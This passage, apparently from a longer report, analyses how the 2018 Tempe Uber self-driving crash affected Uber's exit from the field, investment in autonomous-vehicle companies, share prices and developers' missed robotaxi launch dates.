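The halt alone can't account for a gap like that. The crash may have delayed Uber by longer than the halt itself, since the company lost its main test site and its engineers had to rebuild parts of the software. If the total delay was two years, Khosrowshahi's range would have started in late 2020 without the crash, and Uber might have been close to a first service when it was deciding what to sell. If the delay was only one year, the range would have started in late 2021, and Uber would have gone through the worst of the pandemic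 with no service in return for its spending. The argument that the crash was a major cause of the sale therefore depends on the two-year delay and on Khosrowshahi's forecast being roughly right.

The longer delay looks unlikely. Before the crash, Uber's cars needed human help far too often to have been nine months from carrying passengers without a human driver. Uber would also have had to do much of the rebuilding after Tempe anyway, because no company could run a driverless service with cars whose software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

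Lyft, Uber's main American competitor, had no fatal test crash, but it also sold its self-driving unit, to Toyota in April 2021. Both companies had the problem of paying for years of research out of a ride business that the pandemic had shrunk.

The crash probably delayed and weakened Uber's programme somewhat, which made it easier to give up. Continuing losses and slow technical progress better explain why Uber wanted to get rid of the unit, and the pandemic better explains why it acted in 2020. Uber kept developing its own cars for more than two and a half years after Herzberg died, but some later accounts attribute its exit to the crash alone. Carscoops' *Uber Paused Self-Driving After A Fatal Crash*, published in June 2026, described the crash as having pushed Uber out of the business. It also called Herzberg a cyclist, although she was on foot.

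### Back as a partner and investor

Uber still planned to be involved in self-driving. As part of the Aurora deal, the two companies agreed to work together on launching self-driving vehicles on Uber's network.

By 2026 Uber was spending heavily on other companies' robotaxis. By that June it had committed nearly $500 million to Nuro, a start-up that began with small delivery vehicles, according to Reuters reporting cited by Carscoops. Uber committed another $500 million to Lucid, the electric carmaker that supplies the Gravity SUVs for Nuro's Level 4 driving system. It also promised Rivian up to $1.25 billion through 2031 for a fleet that could grow to 50,000 vehicles, with the first 10,000 due from 2028.

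These commitments come to as much as $2.25 billion, about twice what Uber spent on its own technology from 2016 to 2018. The totals aren't directly comparable, because the commitments cover a longer period and some of the money depends on conditions. But Uber would not be making them if the Tempe crash had scared it away from self-driving. In its 2019 prospectus, Uber warned about cheaper driverless rivals, and that threat is reason enough for it to want robotaxis on its app, even if other companies build them.

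Uber now takes less of the financial risk. When it ran its own programme, it paid the engineers every month whether or not the cars improved, but it invests in Nuro in stages. Uber first joined a $203 million funding round in 2025, which valued Nuro at $6 billion, and added more as Nuro met technical and commercial targets. Further money depends on Nuro testing cars with no safety driver, then carrying passengers, and then expanding the service in 2027. If Nuro doesn't reach the first of these milestones, Uber can withhold the remaining money. It would lose what it had already invested, but it would not have a thousand engineers to pay or a unit to dispose of.

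This doesn't make the research cheaper. Nuro still has to pay for it with money from Uber and other investors, who share the loss if it fails. Uber also won't own the driving system, which leaves it dependent on another company in the way Kalanick had wanted to avoid. If robotaxis do well, Nuro can ask for a larger share of each fare or offer its system to Uber's competitors, as far as the contracts allow.

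Liability also shifts away from Uber, though less completely. In Tempe, Uber was the developer, the operator and the safety driver's employer, so Herzberg's family had hardly anyone else to claim against. If a Nuro system in a Lucid car failed to recognise a pedestrian, the injured person's most obvious claim would be against Nuro for defective software, or against Lucid if the vehicle was at fault. As a shareholder in both, Uber would normally risk only the money it had invested.

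Uber could still face claims of its own, for example that it had sent out cars it had reason to think were unsafe. Its liability would depend largely on who owned and ran the fleet, and on whether the companies had agreed to cover each other's losses. If Uber bought and managed the cars itself, it would take back some of the cost and legal risk that it shed in 2020. No contract could shift the publicity to Nuro. The passenger would have ordered the ride from Uber, so headlines after a death would probably name Uber first.

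## Investment in self-driving companies after the crash

Elaine Herzberg's death could have persuaded investors in other self-driving companies that the technology was riskier, or further from earning money, than they had thought. The first figures seemed to fit that idea. BloombergNEF, a research firm then called Bloomberg New Energy Finance, counted almost $400 million of private investment in connected and autonomous vehicle companies in the first quarter of 2018, 37% less than in the previous quarter. Bloomberg's *Self-Driving Car Pioneers Seen Slowing Their Roll After Crashes* reported the figure in May, in a story about companies becoming more careful.

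The crash can explain very little of that fall, because it happened with only 13 days left in the quarter. A 37% drop to $400 million implies about $635 million in the previous quarter. If investors had kept up that pace until 18 March and then stopped completely, the total would have been about $530 million, a fall of 16%. Investment must therefore have slowed before Herzberg died. Funding rounds also take weeks or months to negotiate, so investors probably decided on much of the late-March funding before the crash.

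Bloomberg did not link the drop in funding to the crash either. Andrew Grant, the BloombergNEF analyst it quoted, thought the accidents had given companies "breathing room" because they could "stop telling investors a growth story". After the crash, Toyota and nuTonomy, a start-up owned by the car-parts maker Aptiv, suspended their tests on American public roads, and the chipmaker Nvidia suspended its own on 27 March. Toyota was worried about the emotional effect of the crash on its test drivers. It remained interested in the technology, and five months later it invested $500 million in Uber.

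### One deal and a record quarter

By August 2018, news reports described a sharp rise in funding. PYMNTS's *Self-Driving Vehicles Face New Speed Bumps* reported that the industry had raised more in the second quarter than in the previous four years combined, but gave no source. Driverless Future's *The auto industry is channeling billions into autonomous vehicle technology* attributed the same comparison to Bloomberg and said it covered both self-driving and connected-car companies. BloombergNEF used the same category for the first quarter, so the first-quarter slump and the second-quarter record probably come from the same data. Neither article gave the second-quarter total.

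SoftBank's investment in Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, probably accounts for most of the record. On 31 May, ten weeks after the crash, SoftBank's Vision Fund announced that it would invest $2.25 billion, more than twice what BloombergNEF had counted for the whole industry in the previous two quarters. The other deals that PYMNTS listed were much smaller. The largest of these, $630 million for the start-up Zoox, was still only a plan in August. Crunchbase News (2018) also reported a $128 million round that spring for the Chinese start-up Roadstar.ai.

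Fortune (2018) reported that SoftBank would pay $900 million of its $2.25 billion investment when the deal closed and the other $1.35 billion once Cruise's cars were ready for commercial deployment. The quarter would have looked much less remarkable if only money actually paid had been counted.

The four-year comparison also depends on a narrow definition of investment. Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars*, published five months before the crash, used public sources to count more than $80 billion in investment, including acquisitions and carmakers' own spending. No quarter of private funding came close to that. Funding in the second quarter of 2018 is good evidence that the crash did not deter one very large investor, but it can't show what the other investors would have done if Herzberg had lived.

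### Yearly totals

Annual figures depend less on the date of any one deal, but each available series has a gap. The *State of Robotics* reports (2024, 2026) from F-Prime, a venture capital firm that invests in robotics, count private investment in companies building self-driving cars, lorries and delivery vehicles for public roads in the Americas, Europe and Israel. F-Prime puts makers of sensors and other components in a separate category, and its figures start in 2019.

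*Q4 2024 Mobility Tech VC Trends* (Geurkink, 2025) gives worldwide figures from before the crash, but they cover all mobility technology, including ride-hailing, electric vehicles and scooters. Both series use data from PitchBook, a company that records private investments. The table lists them separately because combining them would produce a false drop in 2019.

| Year | All mobility technology (Geurkink) | Self-driving vehicles (F-Prime) |
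|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $38.3 billion | – |
| 2017 | $35.3 billion | – |
| 2018 | $58.7 billion | – |
| 2019 | $60.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 2020 | $50.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 2021 | $94.0 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 2022 | $42.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2023 | $26.5 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 2024 | $27.2 billion | $8.4 billion (without Cruise) |
| 2025 | – | $0.9 billion or $1.3 billion |
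| Early 2026 | – | $16 billion (Waymo's round) |

F-Prime gives both figures for 2025 in the same report.

Investment in mobility technology rose by 66% in 2018, the year of the crash. That category also includes scooter companies, but other figures make it unlikely that investment in self-driving companies fell. Oliver Wyman's *Automotive startups grow up* found that investment in automotive start-ups rose by 30% in 2018, to $27.5 billion, and listed self-driving among the four trends guiding it. Citing the AI Index, an annual review led by Stanford University, Verdict reported that self-driving companies received the largest share of private investment in artificial intelligence in 2018 and 2019, at $7.7 billion, or 9.9% of the total.

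Funding for self-driving vehicles then held steady in 2020 and peaked in 2021. A Crunchbase count republished by CryptoRank has a higher figure for 2021, $12.7 billion, but also shows a high point that year. Funding fell steeply in 2022, four years after the Tempe crash. It might have grown faster without the crash, but there is no sign that investors left in the years soon after Herzberg's death.

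### What the big investors bought

The SoftBank deal valued Cruise at $11.5 billion, and GM added $1.1 billion, according to The Hustle's *GM ‘Cruises’ to self-driving dominance with another $2.25B in the tank*. GM had paid $581 million for the company two years earlier. In October 2018 Honda agreed to invest $750 million in Cruise immediately and spend another $2 billion over 12 years, at a valuation of $14.6 billion. Cruise's valuation had risen 27% in just over four months, while Uber's cars were still off the road.

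Volkswagen followed in July 2019 with a $2.6 billion investment in Argo AI, Ford's self-driving partner, which shut down in 2022. The investment consisted of $1 billion in funding and Volkswagen's own self-driving unit, which the companies valued at $1.6 billion.

These totals overstate how much the investors risked at the start. SoftBank, Honda and Volkswagen announced a combined $7.6 billion, but at most $2.65 billion, or 35%, was cash due at the outset. SoftBank never paid its second instalment of $1.35 billion. GM bought SoftBank's stake in March 2022 and took over that commitment.

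SoftBank was cautious about whether Cruise could finish its product. It set the condition that the cars be ready for commercial use, which a company could fail to meet even with a perfect safety record. Investors were also cautious about technical progress for a reason separate from the death, as the industry had not yet run a large service without safety drivers.

The crash may have had more influence on which companies received the money. According to Fortune, Michael Ronen, a managing partner at SoftBank's investment arm, told reporters that Cruise's speed and approach to safety had helped clinch the deal. His comment is only weak evidence, because an executive announcing an investment will praise the company's safety whatever his real reasons. Ford, which was looking for outside investors in the summer of 2018, published a 44-page safety report that described its two-person test crews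 and rigorous driver training. PYMNTS called this almost an "anti-Uber approach". The crash gave Ford a reason to advertise precautions that investors might otherwise have ignored.

Other companies kept making deals, including Volvo, which had built the car that killed Herzberg. In the same quarter as the SoftBank investment, Volvo invested in a sensor start-up as part of its self-driving plans, and Waymo expanded its partnership with the carmaker Fiat Chrysler, according to Morgan Lewis (2018).

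Waymo raised its first money from outside its parent company, Alphabet, in March 2020. The round began at $2.25 billion and grew to $3 billion by May. ABI Research's *After Amassing a Record US$46 Billion In 2019 Funding, the Robotics Industry* warned during the pandemic that self-driving passenger cars could suffer because they were not ready for business. It acknowledged that this had not prevented large investments in Waymo and the Chinese company Pony.ai early that year.

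Waymo's later rounds were even larger. It raised $5.6 billion in 2024, in a round led by Alphabet, and $16 billion in early 2026. F-Prime listed Waymo's valuation as $45 billion in the 2024 round and $126 billion in the 2026 round. The 2026 round was almost as large as F-Prime's total for the sector in 2019 and 2020.

### Larger sums for fewer companies

The trend towards larger deals began well before the crash. Oliver Wyman found that the average investment in an automotive start-up grew from $10 million in 2010 to $39 million in 2018. In May 2018, Crunchbase News looked for independent self-driving companies that had raised at least $50 million and found fewer than it thought readers would expect.

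The average self-driving deal grew by 17% in 2020, to $104 million, according to Free Writings' *A look back at automotive mobility financing trends* (2021). The article also counts $7.3 billion across 105 deals, an average of about $70 million, so the higher figure probably excludes deals whose size was not public. From 2021 to 2025, two companies raised $8.1 billion and $7.3 billion, together roughly 60% of the sector's funding as counted by F-Prime.

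According to Geurkink, investment in self-driving nearly quadrupled in 2024, to $10.8 billion, while the number of deals fell by 22%, to 98. Waymo's round made up just over half of that investment. Without it, the total would still have risen by about 80%, so other companies also benefited, though fewer of them did.

Vidal and Gupta (2026) reported for S&P Global that private equity investors put $23.26 billion into autonomous vehicles between 1 January and 28 April 2026, more than in any full year since at least 2017. Waymo received 69% of it, and $1.75 billion went to Saronic, which makes uncrewed boats. The other companies raised about $5.5 billion in less than four months. That was a faster pace than in 2025, when the whole industry raised $10.18 billion, even though the number of deals was about the same as in an average four months of that year.

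S&P's total for 2025 is at least seven times F-Prime's. S&P counts companies worldwide, including China, as well as suppliers of parts and software. Comparing one firm's figure for 2018 with another's for 2025 could therefore make investment appear to have boomed or collapsed when it had not.

Elizabeth Todd, a private equity lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told Vidal and Gupta that investors preferred companies that could earn revenue and be sold within five to ten years. That preference gives investors a reason to fund the leading companies over the others. It explains the concentration of funding more convincingly than the Tempe crash does, because it also applies to companies that have never had a serious crash.

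### Share prices and abnormal returns

Share prices are of limited use for measuring how investors reacted to the crash, because Uber was still a private company in March 2018 and most of its rivals were either start-ups or small parts of much larger businesses. Zacks, an investment research firm, predicted that the crash would hurt five listed companies: Tesla, Ford, General Motors, Alphabet and Nvidia. It expected a self-driving bill in Congress to stall and consumers to worry about safety, but rated Nvidia's shares a "Strong Buy" in the same article.

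Nvidia's shares fell by 7.8% on 27 March, the day news broke that the company had suspended its road tests. Its market value dropped by around $11 billion, about 20 times its automotive sales in the previous financial year, which made up only about 6% of its revenue. Investors may have lost hope of much larger automotive sales in future, but the pause in testing is unlikely to explain the whole fall. Technology shares fell generally that day, and the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards them, lost 2.9%.

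Economists separate a company's news from the market's movements by calculating an abnormal return, which is the difference between a share's actual return and the return it would normally have had given what the market did that day:

abnormal return = *R* − (*α* + *β* × *M*)

*R* is the share's return and *M* is the market's. *β* measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and *α* is the share's average return on a day when the market does not move. Researchers estimate *α* and *β* from a period before the event, often about a year of trading.

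If Nvidia's *β* was 1.5, a plausible value for a volatile technology company, and *α* was close to zero, the market's fall would account for 1.5 × 2.9%, or about 4.4 percentage points, of the drop in Nvidia's shares. The abnormal return would be roughly −3.4%, less than half of the reported fall. With a *β* of 2, it would be −2%.

Even Nvidia's abnormal return of −3.4% might be due to chance. If its abnormal returns on ordinary days had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, a 3.4-point drop would be 1.7 standard deviations, short of the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance.

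An event study averages abnormal returns over many companies or many similar events, so that unrelated news tends to cancel out. A study of Tempe alone would lose much of that advantage. The crash happened on a Sunday night, technology shares fell on Monday because of a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and the fatal Tesla crash followed on Friday. A study of many self-driving crashes would be more reliable if it separated driver-assistance systems such as Autopilot from cars that drive themselves.

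An abnormal return measures only how much news changed investors' view of a company's value over a few days. It can't show whether they were right, or whether a private start-up would find it harder to raise money a year later.

By 2020, stock market investors were willing to buy into self-driving again. Companies working on the technology went public in 2020 and 2021 at combined initial valuations of more than $50 billion, according to *Crunchbase* (2022). By October 2022, their shares had fallen so far that the *Crunchbase* headline described the companies as driving off a cliff. Buyers of those shares already knew about the Tempe crash, so it can hardly have been the news that later changed their minds.

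### What analysts thought Waymo was worth

Driverless Future reported that analysts at the investment bank Morgan Stanley valued Waymo at $70 billion in 2017 and $175 billion in 2018. They raised their estimate in August, less than five months after Herzberg's death. Waymo was preparing to open a commercial service in the Phoenix metropolitan area, which includes Tempe.

In September 2019 Morgan Stanley cut its estimate of Waymo's value by 40%, to $105 billion. Its analysts said the industry was moving towards commercial services more slowly than they had expected and Waymo still depended on safety drivers, both of which suggested that revenue would come later.

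The Tempe crash could have contributed to that delay indirectly, since a company that had watched Uber's programme collapse might keep its safety drivers for longer. But Waymo would have needed them anyway until its cars could drive safely without them, and Morgan Stanley's lowered valuation was still 50% above its valuation from before the crash. Judging by these figures, expectations seem to have risen too far in 2018 and then partly come back down, with little sign that the crash caused a lasting loss of value.

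All three figures were based on estimates of future profits, and nobody had offered to buy Waymo at those prices. The 2024 funding round valued Waymo at $45 billion, less than half of Morgan Stanley's reduced figure of $105 billion. No funding round valued it above $105 billion until 2026.

### Why the money left in 2022 and came back

The fall in self-driving investment coincided with a general fall in venture capital. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* put worldwide venture investment at more than $800 billion in 2021 and about 47% lower in 2025. Between 2021 and 2023, investment in AI companies fell by 52%, while F-Prime's total for self-driving vehicles fell by 77%.

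Rising interest rates are one reason for the general decline. The US central bank raised its main rate from almost zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by the middle of 2023. When investors can earn more from safe bonds, they demand a higher return from risky companies, and this hurts companies with distant profits most. An investor who wants 10% a year will pay $386 today for $1,000 due in ten years. One who wants 15% will pay $247, or 36% less. If the $1,000 is due in three years, the price falls by only 12%, from $751 to $658.

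Other robotics companies faced the same interest rates, but investment in them fell much less. F-Prime has a category for companies that build robots for a particular industry, such as warehousing, medicine or defence. Investment in these companies rose from $6.0 billion in 2021 to $6.9 billion in 2022, while investment in self-driving vehicles more than halved. In 2023, investment in the industry-specific companies fell to $4.1 billion, which was 32% below its 2021 level. Self-driving investment fell 77% over the same two years.

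Interest rates may still explain some of that difference, because a warehouse robot can start earning money sooner than a robotaxi. The rest probably comes from disappointment with self-driving. F-Prime's *Robotics* reported that investors had begun to question how many of the companies would reach a commercial product. In 2023, 80% of the self-driving investment that F-Prime counted went to lorries, which spend much of their time on motorways and meet fewer pedestrians.

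Slow revenue and technical delay are hard to separate, because a robotaxi company can't save the cost of drivers until its cars work without them. Even if the eventual profits are the same, a five-year delay halves their present value at a required return of 15%.

The same arithmetic roughly shows how much the Tempe crash could have mattered. If it delayed the whole industry by a year, which is a high estimate given that many companies kept testing, it would have reduced the present value of future profits by 9% at a required return of 10%, or by 13% at 15%. Funding does not change in exact proportion to value, but it would have to be extremely sensitive to value for a loss of that size to explain much of a 77% fall four years later.

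Safety concerns affected investment again in 2023, when self-driving funding fell from $9.2 billion to $7 billion. Oliver Wyman's *Mobility startup investment favors EV-related tech* attributed the fall partly to those concerns, and also to economic conditions and the large sums that American companies had already raised in 2022. By then investors had more recent incidents than Tempe to worry about, including the Cruise crash in San Francisco that October. GM later stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

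Progress in AI may also have helped the recovery. Geurkink (2025), in *Mobility Tech VC Trends*, listed the dominance of AI-driven autonomous driving as a key takeaway from the third quarter of 2025. Newer systems learn more of their driving from data and rely less on hand-written rules, which could make it cheaper to expand to new cities. Wayve, a British company using this approach, raised $1.2 billion in February 2026, according to PitchBook's *Autonomous Vehicles*.

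But the timing of investment in self-driving companies does not closely match enthusiasm for AI. Venture investment in AI companies was back at its 2021 level in 2025, yet F-Prime found hardly any new private investment in self-driving vehicles in the West that year. It attributed this to companies still spending the money they had raised earlier.

Waymo's service better explains the largest sums. F-Prime considered Waymo the only Western company with a meaningful number of self-driving vehicles in use, and investors gave it most of the new money. Kyle Kreshover, a private equity lawyer at Clifford Chance, told Vidal and Gupta that Waymo's success in several cities had built some public trust and made profits look closer. Comfort with robotaxis declined in the AAA Foundation's surveys between 2019 and 2025, which gives little support to his claim about trust. But investors may not need most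 people to feel comfortable, as long as enough people pay for rides.

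## What companies promised before and after the crash

Before the crash, several developers had told investors and the public when they would begin carrying passengers without a human driver, and most missed those dates. A common explanation is that the crash slowed the industry. The Los Angeles Times' *GM to run robot cars in San Francisco without human backups* (2020) reported that progress had "slowed markedly" after Uber's car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The companies' own statements can help test this explanation, because a company that was already lowering expectations in 2017 was not reacting to the crash the following year.

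Companies use announced dates to attract investors, partners and engineers, so the dates are not neutral forecasts. When a company misses a date, it explains the delay to the same people. An executive's statements from before the delay are often more informative than the reason the company gave later.

The table separates limited-area driverless services (Level 4) from full autonomy (Level 5). Ford's promise comes from a press release that Electrek (2016) reprinted, GM's from an investor event covered by Vanian (2017), and Tesla's from a list of Elon Musk's forecasts compiled by Electrek. Uber's date comes from a plan that the New York Times uncovered, and the company had not publicly committed to it.

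| Speaker and date | Promise | Due | Type | Later revision | Stated reason | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | "High-volume, fully autonomous vehicle for ride sharing" | 2021 | Limited area | April 2019: "narrow" uses only | Problem "so complex" | Missed; Ford stopped funding Argo AI in 2022 |
| GM, November 2017 | Self-driving taxi service in cities | 2019 | Limited area | July 2019: postponed, no new date | More testing needed to prove safety | Cruise opened driverless rides in February 2022; GM later stopped funding them |
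| Waymo, November 2017 | Public trips with nobody in the driver's seat | "Over the next few months" | Limited area | – | – | Some test riders had taken such trips by December 2018 |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Commercial service for the public around Phoenix | 2018 | Limited area | December 2018: existing test riders only, with safety drivers | Riders' "comfort and convenience" | Driverless and open to the public from October 2020 |
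| Uber, before the crash | Self-driving service in Arizona | December 2018 | Limited area | November 2019: simple routes in three to five years | – | Uber handed the unit to Aurora in January 2021 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | "Over a million robotaxis on the road" | 2020 | Full autonomy | New dates in most later years | January 2026: 10 billion miles of data needed | Limited-area service in Texas and Florida |
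| Volkswagen, October 2022 | Self-driving vans that customers can book in Hamburg | 2025 | Limited area | – | – | Vans still had safety drivers in 2025 |

Waymo opened driverless rides to the public almost two years after its deadline, and Cruise just over two years after its own.

### The forecast of a slowdown

On 2 May 2018, six weeks after the crash, BloombergNEF predicted that developers would become more careful. Bloomberg reported that BloombergNEF had described the recent accidents as slowing a "mad rush" into self-driving, and Insurance Journal ran the same story as *Drive to Autonomous Vehicles Slows After Series of Accidents* (2018). BloombergNEF analyst Andrew Grant thought the accidents had shown the downside of hurrying to market and had already led some companies to slow down.

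The prediction is hard to judge because news reports of it give no size or date for the slowdown. Toyota and nuTonomy suspended testing only temporarily. The main deadlines did not change that spring. Waymo had just repeated its deadline, GM kept its 2019 deadline until 2019, and Ford kept its 2021 deadline even longer.

Grant was right that developers would eventually slow down. But their public revisions came nine to sixteen months after Herzberg's death, which is a long time for a reaction to a shock. Companies may have slowed their work well before they admitted it.

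### Waymo's launch with safety drivers aboard

Waymo had the most ambitious near-term plan. In November 2017 it began running some cars in the Phoenix area with nobody in the driver's seat, and Waymo (2017) promised to invite the public to ride in such cars "over the next few months". By that November, its cars had driven 3.5 million miles on public roads, and the company had run more than 20,000 scenario tests on a private track.

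The crash did not change this plan at first. Nine days after it, Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, announced that the commercial service would start "not in 2019, or 2020 or sometime after that, but this year" (Inverse, 2018). A few days earlier, he had told a conference of car dealers that he was confident Waymo's technology could handle a pedestrian with a bicycle. The Drive's *Waymo Pushes Ahead With Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service Plans Despite Uber Crash* reported that the service would cover about 100 square miles and grow to 600, and suggested that Waymo was becoming more aggressive while other companies reassessed.

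In November 2018, The Information reported that Waymo had moved safety drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced cars within roughly the past month because of safety concerns. For the previous year, those employees had generally sat in the passenger seat or the back. Waymo was also testing these cars in only about 60 square miles, or 5% of the Phoenix metropolitan area.

Waymo reportedly put safety drivers back in its autonomous cars after its own vehicles were involved in several recent traffic incidents, according to Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018). In June a safety driver had apparently fallen asleep, switched off the software by accident and crashed. Waymo put a second employee on daytime shifts, as it already did at night, and began installing cameras to detect drowsy drivers. It also hired Deborah Hersman, a former NTSB chair,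 to oversee safety.

Waymo kept the driver's seat empty in some cars for about seven months after Herzberg's death, so the Tempe crash can't have been the immediate reason for putting drivers back. Waymo's own incidents are a better explanation. The crash may still have influenced how Waymo responded to them, since Uber also adopted two-person crews and driver-facing alarms when it resumed testing a month later.

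Krafcik was also speaking more cautiously in public. On 13 November he called the technology "really, really hard" and said it would not be everywhere for decades, according to Bloomberg's *Self-driving cars won't be the norm for decades* (2018). He told CNN (2018) that Level 5 was a "somewhat unreasonable expectation" and hardly necessary, because people rarely drive from San Francisco to Santiago. He was talking about full autonomy, not retreating from Waymo's promise of a service limited to one area in 2018.

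Waymo met its December deadline only in a narrow sense. Its Waymo One service was open to hundreds of people who had already been riding in the test cars, and trained drivers supervised every trip. Waymo (2018) explained that self-driving was new to many people, "so we're proceeding carefully with the comfort and convenience of our riders in mind". The announcement did not mention Tempe. Phoenix New Times (2018) noted how different this was from Krafcik's message in March.

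The clearest argument that the crash caused the retreat came from outside the company. Brad Templeton, a consultant who had worked on Google's self-driving team in its early years, wrote in Robohub's *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but…* (2018) that the death had made the public, developers and governments "skittish". He thought people would no longer tolerate mistakes as they normally would. Waymo therefore had to avoid an accident, in his view, especially in the Phoenix area and especially one that people could blame on haste or on removing safety drivers.

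Templeton's reasoning is plausible, because a crash that would have been a local story in 2017 could have threatened the whole programme in late 2018. But he was guessing at Waymo's motives, and as a self-described "booster" of the company he had some reason to prefer a kind explanation. He also called the 2018 target audacious and saw "no shame or surprise" in missing it. If he was right, Waymo would probably have been late even without the Uber crash.

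He also found it odd that the launch video showed a Waymo car on Mill Avenue, about 1,100 feet from where Herzberg died. Waymo told him this was unintentional. It is a small detail, but a company planning its launch around the crash would probably have checked where the video was filmed.

Most likely, Waymo's software and staff were not ready, and the Tempe crash made the company less willing to take a chance on them. By September 2026, its driverless service was open in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), but its fleet was still well short of the 20,000 Jaguar cars that Krafcik had described as an ultimate goal in March 2018. In October 2026, Waymo had about 4,000 cars of all kinds and reportedly planned to reach 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

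### Ford's doubts came first

Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, lowered expectations seven months before the crash. Under his predecessor, Mark Fields, the company had promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals by 2021. Hackett, who had been running Ford's self-driving unit, replaced Fields in May 2017. That August, he said a vehicle that could drive "anywhere, anytime, in any circumstance" would take "longer than 2021", and that "every manufacturer will tell you that". *Ford CEO Hackett Sets Aside 2021 Autonomous Vehicle Deadline* (Meyer, 2017) also quotes his complaint about the media's "romanticism" over how the technology worked.

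In April 2019, Ford CEO Jim Hackett told the Detroit Economic Club, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Naughton reported for IndustryWeek that Ford's first self-driving car was still due in 2021, but that Hackett expected its uses to be "narrow, what we call geo-fenced, because the problem is so complex". He did not give the crash as a reason. A geo-fenced car can drive itself only inside a mapped boundary.

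This speech added little to what Hackett had said in 2017, though many people took it as the moment when a large carmaker admitted the truth. It also changed Ford's formal promise less than it seemed to. The vehicle Ford had promised in 2016 was Level 4, so it was always going to be limited to certain areas. Hackett gave up the "high-volume" part of the promise and contradicted the popular impression that the vehicle would work anywhere, which Ford had done little to correct.

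Hackett also had a reason to lower expectations that was unrelated to safety or engineering, since new chief executives often drop their predecessors' boldest promises early to avoid being blamed for missing them. That may partly explain his 2017 remarks, but Ford still had these doubts before Herzberg died. The crash may have made it easier for him to go from saying "longer than 2021" in 2017 to "we overestimated" in 2019.

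### Cruise and the difficulty of proving safety

In November 2017, when GM promised a taxi service for 2019, its president, Dan Ammann, told investors that safety would be the "deciding factor" in when the company removed the driver, and that the "bar is very high". Ammann later became chief executive of Cruise, and in July 2019 he gave much the same reason for postponing the service.

GM had been preparing people for the delay. In April, its chief executive, Mary Barra, declined to repeat the 2019 goal (White, 2019, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*). In the July announcement, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2019), Ammann wrote that Cruise needed many more test miles to reach "the level of performance and safety validation required". He did not set a new date, but he told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that a public launch was still "around the corner".

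A simple calculation shows why validation takes so long. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a company wants to show, from driving alone, that its cars are no more deadly than that. If deaths occur at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−*rn*)

To be 95% confident, the company must drive far enough that a fleet with the human death rate would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean record. That requires

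*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ *r* ≈ 3 ÷ (1.1 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 270 million miles

The 3.5 million miles Waymo had driven by November 2017 were far too few to show how its cars' death rate compared with that of human drivers. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a 96% chance of covering that distance without a death. Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that even by December 2026, Waymo had driven just over 200 million miles autonomously.

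Developers therefore rely on indirect evidence, such as minor crashes, which happen far more often, and tests on tracks or in simulation. Someone has to decide how much of it is enough. The Tempe crash didn't change the arithmetic, but a death caused by a competitor could well have led Cruise to ask for more evidence before it removed its drivers.

There are hints of this in Ammann's remarks. He wrote that "move fast and break things" was the wrong attitude for such a system, and that Cruise would launch only when it could show a net benefit to road safety. In the interview he stressed the need for wide public acceptance, since the company could lose the support of regulators and the public after any mishap. The newspaper's reporter brought up Tempe in the same article, but Ammann did not mention it in any of his quoted remarks.

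More than a year after the crash, a Cruise spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the company was in "a trust race as much as it is a technology race". One would expect the crash to cause such concern about public acceptance, but a sensible executive would have expressed it anyway about driverless cars in San Francisco.

Cruise opened its driverless rides to the public on 1 February 2022, starting with a small number of users. Although GM had been cautious about the launch date, Barra told shareholders that the milestone brought Cruise closer to $50 billion in annual revenue by the end of the decade (Fortune, 2022).

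### Rare situations and the end of Argo AI

When Volkswagen announced its investment in Ford's partner Argo AI in July 2019, Argo's chief executive, Bryan Salesky, said that "you see all kinds of crazy things on the road", that they were "not all that infrequent", and that a car had to handle all of them. He thought driverless cars that could go anywhere were "way in the future".

An invented example shows how situations that are each rare can be common taken together. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange situation, and a car meets each kind once in a million miles. It will meet one of them every 100 miles on average. If the software can handle 99% of the kinds, the car will still meet one that it can't handle every 10,000 miles on average. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would have about ten such encounters daily. Not all of them would be dangerous, but the company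 wouldn't know in advance which ones were.

This helps explain why so many companies set dates that were too early. A car that handles nearly every situation looks almost finished, but the remaining work is on situations that engineers seldom see.

Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and it closed. Argo had been running taxis with Lyft in Miami and Austin. It had about 2,000 employees after cutting 150 jobs that July. Ford recorded a $2.7 billion loss on its investment. Jim Farley, Ford's chief executive, told investors that the industry had put more than $100 billion into Level 4 driving, "yet no one has defined a profitable business model at scale" (Wessling, 2022, *Ford CEO gives insight into Argo AI's shutdown*).

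Farley also called the wide deployment of Level 4 cars "perhaps the toughest technical problem of our time". He wanted cheaper and more reliable sensors, software that needed less computing power, and neural networks that could drive more safely than a person in a complicated city. Ford moved its money to Level 2 and 3 driver assistance, which it could put in the cars it already sold. In its earnings release, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, Ford said that in 2017 it had expected to have Level 4 technology on the market by 2021, "but things have changed".

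Farley was explaining a large loss, so he had a motive to describe the problem as too hard for everyone, though Cruise had opened driverless rides eight months earlier and Waymo two years earlier. His complaint about profits is harder to dismiss, because neither service was close to covering its costs. But that complaint is hard to connect to Tempe, since having spent billions with no profit in sight is reason enough to stop, even without a competitor's crash four years earlier.

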